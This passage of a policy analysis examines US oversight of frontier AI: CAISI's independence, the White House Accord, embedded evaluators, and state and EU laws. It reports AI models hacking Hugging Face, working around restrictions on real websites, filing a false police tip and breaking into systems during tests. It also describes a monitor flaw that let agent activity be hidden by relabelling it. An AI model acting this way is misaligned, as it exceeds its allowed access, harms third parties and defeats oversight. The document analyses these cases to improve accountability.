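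Secret rules make it harder to recognise either kind of failure. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model launched on time because it passed a demanding test or because officials accepted the developer's assurances, or whether a launch was late because the developer found a fault or because the government pressured it for reasons unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the present arrangement might hide it if it had.

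### Closer to the White House

The White House's involvement in running CAISI seems to have begun before the June order. *The Information* reported in October that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the centre jointly with him. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

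According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The supporters have a point, because CAISI had the technical knowledge in June but almost no influence, and an office that nobody consults does not protect the public, however independent it is. Britain also offers some evidence that a testing body can be close to government and still publish criticism. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, has served as the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute has continued to criticise named models publicly.

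In the American case, though, the same people hold several kinds of control. Cairncross helped to stop CAISI from publishing, and his office's request kept new models from British testers. If senior CAISI staff also report to him, one official can influence what the American testers do, what the public learns from them and whether an ally can check their work. An elected government is entitled to direct its officials, and the decision to withdraw a product probably belongs with politicians. But the government should not be able to stop others from finding out whether its testers agreed with that decision.

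This problem differs from capture by industry, and in some ways developers have sided with the centre. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the publication pause became public, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may be acting partly out of self-interest. A developer may prefer to deal with technical staff who use predictable methods and cannot block a launch, rather than with cabinet members who can withdraw a product over a weekend.

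CAISI's small budget adds to its dependence. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

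The difference between CAISI and UK AISI may already affect results. The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none credited to CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since part of its work is classified and it has found flaws in OpenAI's products before. But if it finds less, or cannot talk about what it finds, it will struggle to persuade Congress to increase its funding.

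Some members of Congress want to strengthen the centre. One draft bill would authorise $100 million for it and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. A more modest bill would raise its funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make it harder for any administration to sideline. Some legislators have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth. A move might reduce the conflict between testing companies and promoting them, but it would do much less to reduce pressure from the White House, since the president directs those departments too.

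### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration took a much gentler approach to the same companies. After a meeting with Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four parts:

- Each company will have controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
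- An internal team will have enough authority to make those controls work.
- An outside auditor will assess them.
- An independent committee of the company's board will review the results.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. A moral obligation can have some force when a company cares about its reputation, and six chief executives made this one in public. But this only works if the public can tell when a company has broken its word, and the accord's terms are so general that a company could keep them while doing very little.

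Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. This is close to a definition of deference, since he treated the government's lack of knowledge as a reason to rely on the companies. He added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that brought a legal case against Facebook for breaking its privacy promises.

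The companies' leaders described the accord differently. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start and said it would not be the only thing they did. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more guarded, saying ways of addressing AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. On the day of the meeting, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before one of its systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An internal team with real authority might have prevented that, but the accord lets each company decide how much authority its team has.

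Outside reactions were also mixed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the joint commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

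In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms offer more when they expect a law to follow if they don't. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But Trump has opposed federal legislation, and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that consensus on it was elusive. The administration had already shown in June that it could hurt a developer without a new law. It still accepted mild terms in September, which suggests that it cared more about who could use a dangerous model than about how developers controlled their own work. It called both arrangements voluntary, although it had coerced developers over access to their models and deferred to them on internal controls.

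The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, after the companies had met the administration's new AI task force, the White House published five, which Stan sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
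| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene the board's independent committee |

The dates are an improvement because outsiders can at least ask whether a company has met them. But each auditor may arrive a month before there is a standard to audit against, and the company will write that standard itself. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the last item commits a company only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

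As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. CAISI would be an obvious choice, since it already has testing agreements with most of the signatories, but it was not among the offices that Stan lists at the December meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Of the five commitments, only the plan for technical controls requires a company to announce anything. A company could miss the other four deadlines without the public knowing, unless the company, its auditor or the task force disclosed it.

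## Outside measurements of AI companies' promises and of evaluators' independence

The White House Accord's predecessor was a set of eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, keep unreleased models secure and reward outsiders who found faults. The White House did not set up any way to monitor these promises, so outside researchers later tried to work out what the companies had done.

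### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions about whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

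The researchers relied on documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13 per cent.

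| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Some of the points were easy to earn. Several companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they did not make models that produce either. Every company reported what its model could do, which also helps advertise the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

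The score for securing weights is the most worrying, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 23 per cent, because one of its tables credits Palantir with full marks while the text lists the company at zero.)

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to tell the public anything. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it could therefore score the same as one that left them exposed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of security measures would help a thief. Wang and colleagues may also have missed documents, because companies take pages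 down or bury them deep in their websites.

The zeros are still informative. At least one company earned each of the three security points, so companies can evidently disclose something about their defences without ruining them.

A point does not prove that a company kept its promise either. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All the evidence came from the companies, which could judge their own conduct generously. Salesforce said it had kept its promise on outside fault-finding by paying people who report security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

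The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies because the law required both to report their emissions. AI companies filed no such reports, and most of the leading American developers had signed, so there were few non-signatories for comparison.

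### Grading the companies' own rules

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do if a model had them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

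Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median of 20 per cent when matching the best would have earned 75 per cent. Companies have little excuse for this gap, because deciding who is responsible for risk requires no new science. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail.

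The wording of the promises was often too vague for anyone to detect a breach. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important steps like pausing development. All the companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

These percentages depend on SaferAI's idea of a good framework, which at least one of the same researchers had helped develop. They also measure what companies wrote, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one with a vague framework.

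### Promises that changed

Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They recognise that a company may have good reasons to revise a framework as it learns more, but outsiders cannot tell adaptation from backsliding if the company does not explain the change. Several cases are on the public record:

- In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
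- In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.
- xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It published one in August.
- In early 2026 Anthropic gave up its firm commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

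OpenAI's clause shows how standards can fall across an industry. If each company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, one company's careless launch allows all the others to relax theirs. However, a company that keeps its safeguards regardless may lose customers, and the careless rival's model will be available anyway.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the 2026 change, argues that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of fixed barriers to release. But the commentary approves of the company saying so openly, since the company could have kept the promise on paper and broken it later. The change shows overseers that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it would hurt the company.

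Anthropic also strengthened some commitments. It now publishes regular risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them. In September 2026 the company promised to let outside evaluators work inside its offices.

### Who lets the evaluators in

An outside evaluator usually gets non-public access to a model because the developer invites it. Some developers pay for the work. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but still needs their permission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that the developer controls the terms whether or not it pays, so even an unpaid evaluator may have to accept limits on what it reports. Evaluators' independence is also at risk because they and developers' staff often move in the same social circles and think about AI risks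 in similar ways.

Until 2026 most evaluators tested a nearly finished model over a remote connection. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo sells its expertise as an evaluator and wanted embedded access for itself, but the Hugging Face hack supports its argument, because OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing.

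In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. The system monitored only activity labelled as coming from a particular Anthropic product, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity and hide it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

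The evaluators' access and freedom to publish have varied a lot:

| Work | What evaluators could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Part of the internal monitoring system | METR published findings with sensitive details redacted |
| METR's report on four developers, May 2026 | Non-public information and answers to a questionnaire | METR needed no developer's approval, but did not mark every omission |
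| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Records of the Hugging Face incident, but not the model involved | OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require some redactions |

The OpenAI investigation shows how much the terms can limit even a serious inquiry. METR and Redwood, an AI safety research group, planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to fill gaps in earlier drafts. They could not question the model or directly inspect the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

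### The September offers and the dispute over publishing

In September 2026 Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host evaluators and give them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on 12 September. Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, then set out conditions the companies would have to meet.

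What evaluators could publish soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over this. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

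The worry about trade secrets is legitimate, because an evaluator who spends months with one developer will learn things that would save a competitor a great deal of money, even if nobody intends to pass them on. But the same information can also reveal a danger. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact commercially sensitive information but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. If an evaluator found that Anthropic's monitor misses half of what its agents do, the finding would be unfavourable, and Anthropic could also reasonably call it commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell readers whether any redaction affects their conclusions. This would not settle every argument, but readers would know when something important was missing.

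Reuters also reports that the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. The second rule would protect secrets but reduce independence, because an evaluator who works inside only one company has nothing to compare it with and more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Research on factory auditors also gives some reason to expect that examiners will record fewer problems at companies they know well. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay continuously because a developer's systems change so quickly, but suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review their findings.

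Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and would publish its results. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named as evaluators SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture may not meet the second condition, because it has a large business helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. Its income does not depend on Anthropic, but a harsh report could still hurt a partnership that earns it money.

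On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It called the agreements a first phase, so it may still provide the fuller access later.

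Both companies still choose their own evaluators, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the audit reform. Even a well-chosen evaluator has to take a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that the best existing practice had reached only the first.

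### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company need its employees to speak freely. On 9 October 2026, four weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

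The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that the company's policy forbids sharing. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether that happened and whether dismissal was a fair response. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, which is some evidence that it was not trying to exclude METR.

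Whoever is right, the dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious. Charnock and colleagues had already warned that employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions where evaluators could not see them. A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing with its evaluators in advance on what employees may tell them and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules.

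### What Anthropic reported about its own models

On the day OpenAI announced the dismissals, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

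This is better than many examples of self-reporting in other industries. Anthropic admitted something embarrassing about its main product and changed its procedures, even though this somewhat hindered its own testing. Southwest Airlines disclosed missed inspections but kept flying the aircraft.

One case shows the limits of relying on a company to report its own incidents. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

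Anthropic may have been honest in October and still have left the police uninformed for two months, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Charnock and colleagues describe three earlier incidents that Anthropic also did not notice at first, in which its models got onto the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The victims of such incidents may not notice either, since a false tip from a model looks much like a false tip from a person.

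Outsiders also cannot tell how many incidents Anthropic missed or left out. Random checks could give an estimate, as they did in Telle's Norwegian experiment. An embedded evaluator could search a random sample of Claude's activity records for unintended actions. If the evaluator found many that Anthropic's search had missed, the October report would be less reassuring.

### Promises that become duties

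Since 2025 several governments have given some of these promises legal force:

| Law or code | What others can check | What still depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Whether a large developer publishes a framework, explains changes and reports serious incidents | Whether the framework is strict enough and the developer notices its incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 | Whether an outside auditor finds that the developer obeys the law, each year from 2028 | Whether the developer picks a demanding auditor |
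| California's SB 813, passed in September 2026 | Whether the state has recognised an evaluator as expert and independent | Whether any developer hires one |
| The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Whether developers that sign give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and model reports | Whether the public learns enough to judge the developer or the AI Office |

SB 53 addresses the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues criticised. A large developer that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must also follow the framework it has published, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks say, so Anthropic could still weaken its commitment to pause, as long as it explained why.

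The fine may even encourage vague promises. If one company has promised to pause at a measured level of danger and another has promised only to consider pausing, and both carry on past that level, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for large developers. A developer must have annual revenue above $500 million to count as large, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

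SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not have qualified, because the definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. The deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring can take two months to notice an incident and still report it on time. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These give officials some view of models that the public never sees, though the developers write the summaries themselves.

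The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI would struggle to use this protection for conversations with an evaluator.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a competent and financially independent outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer still chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the work. An auditor with many other clients might meet the financial independence rule and still want to be rehired. The audit covers compliance with the law, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could still get a good result.

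Under California's SB 813, evaluators can apply to a state agency for recognition by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use them. A recognised evaluator might win more work because customers or insurers trust its findings. A Connecticut pilot scheme gives companies a more direct incentive by letting those that pass verification use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits.

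Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, so a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires independent outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching for one. Developers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days of learning of them, depending on the harm. The AI Office can ask for much more information than the public will see, so outsiders will have to judge the office partly by whether it acts on what it learns.

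Some developers have supported such laws. Anthropic backed both SB 53 and SB 315, and in June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on agencies such as the FAA. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. But the government would act under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. *Key Institutional Considerations* objects that such a high threshold would leave out the more common harms of AI. It would also leave officials unable to act against a developer whose monitoring was failing but whose models did not yet pose an imminent threat.

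Congress is also considering the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an evaluator licensed through the Commerce Department. Because the department could withdraw the licence, evaluators would have a reason to be accurate that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. But that reason would be weak if the department, which also promotes American AI companies, were unwilling to withdraw licences.
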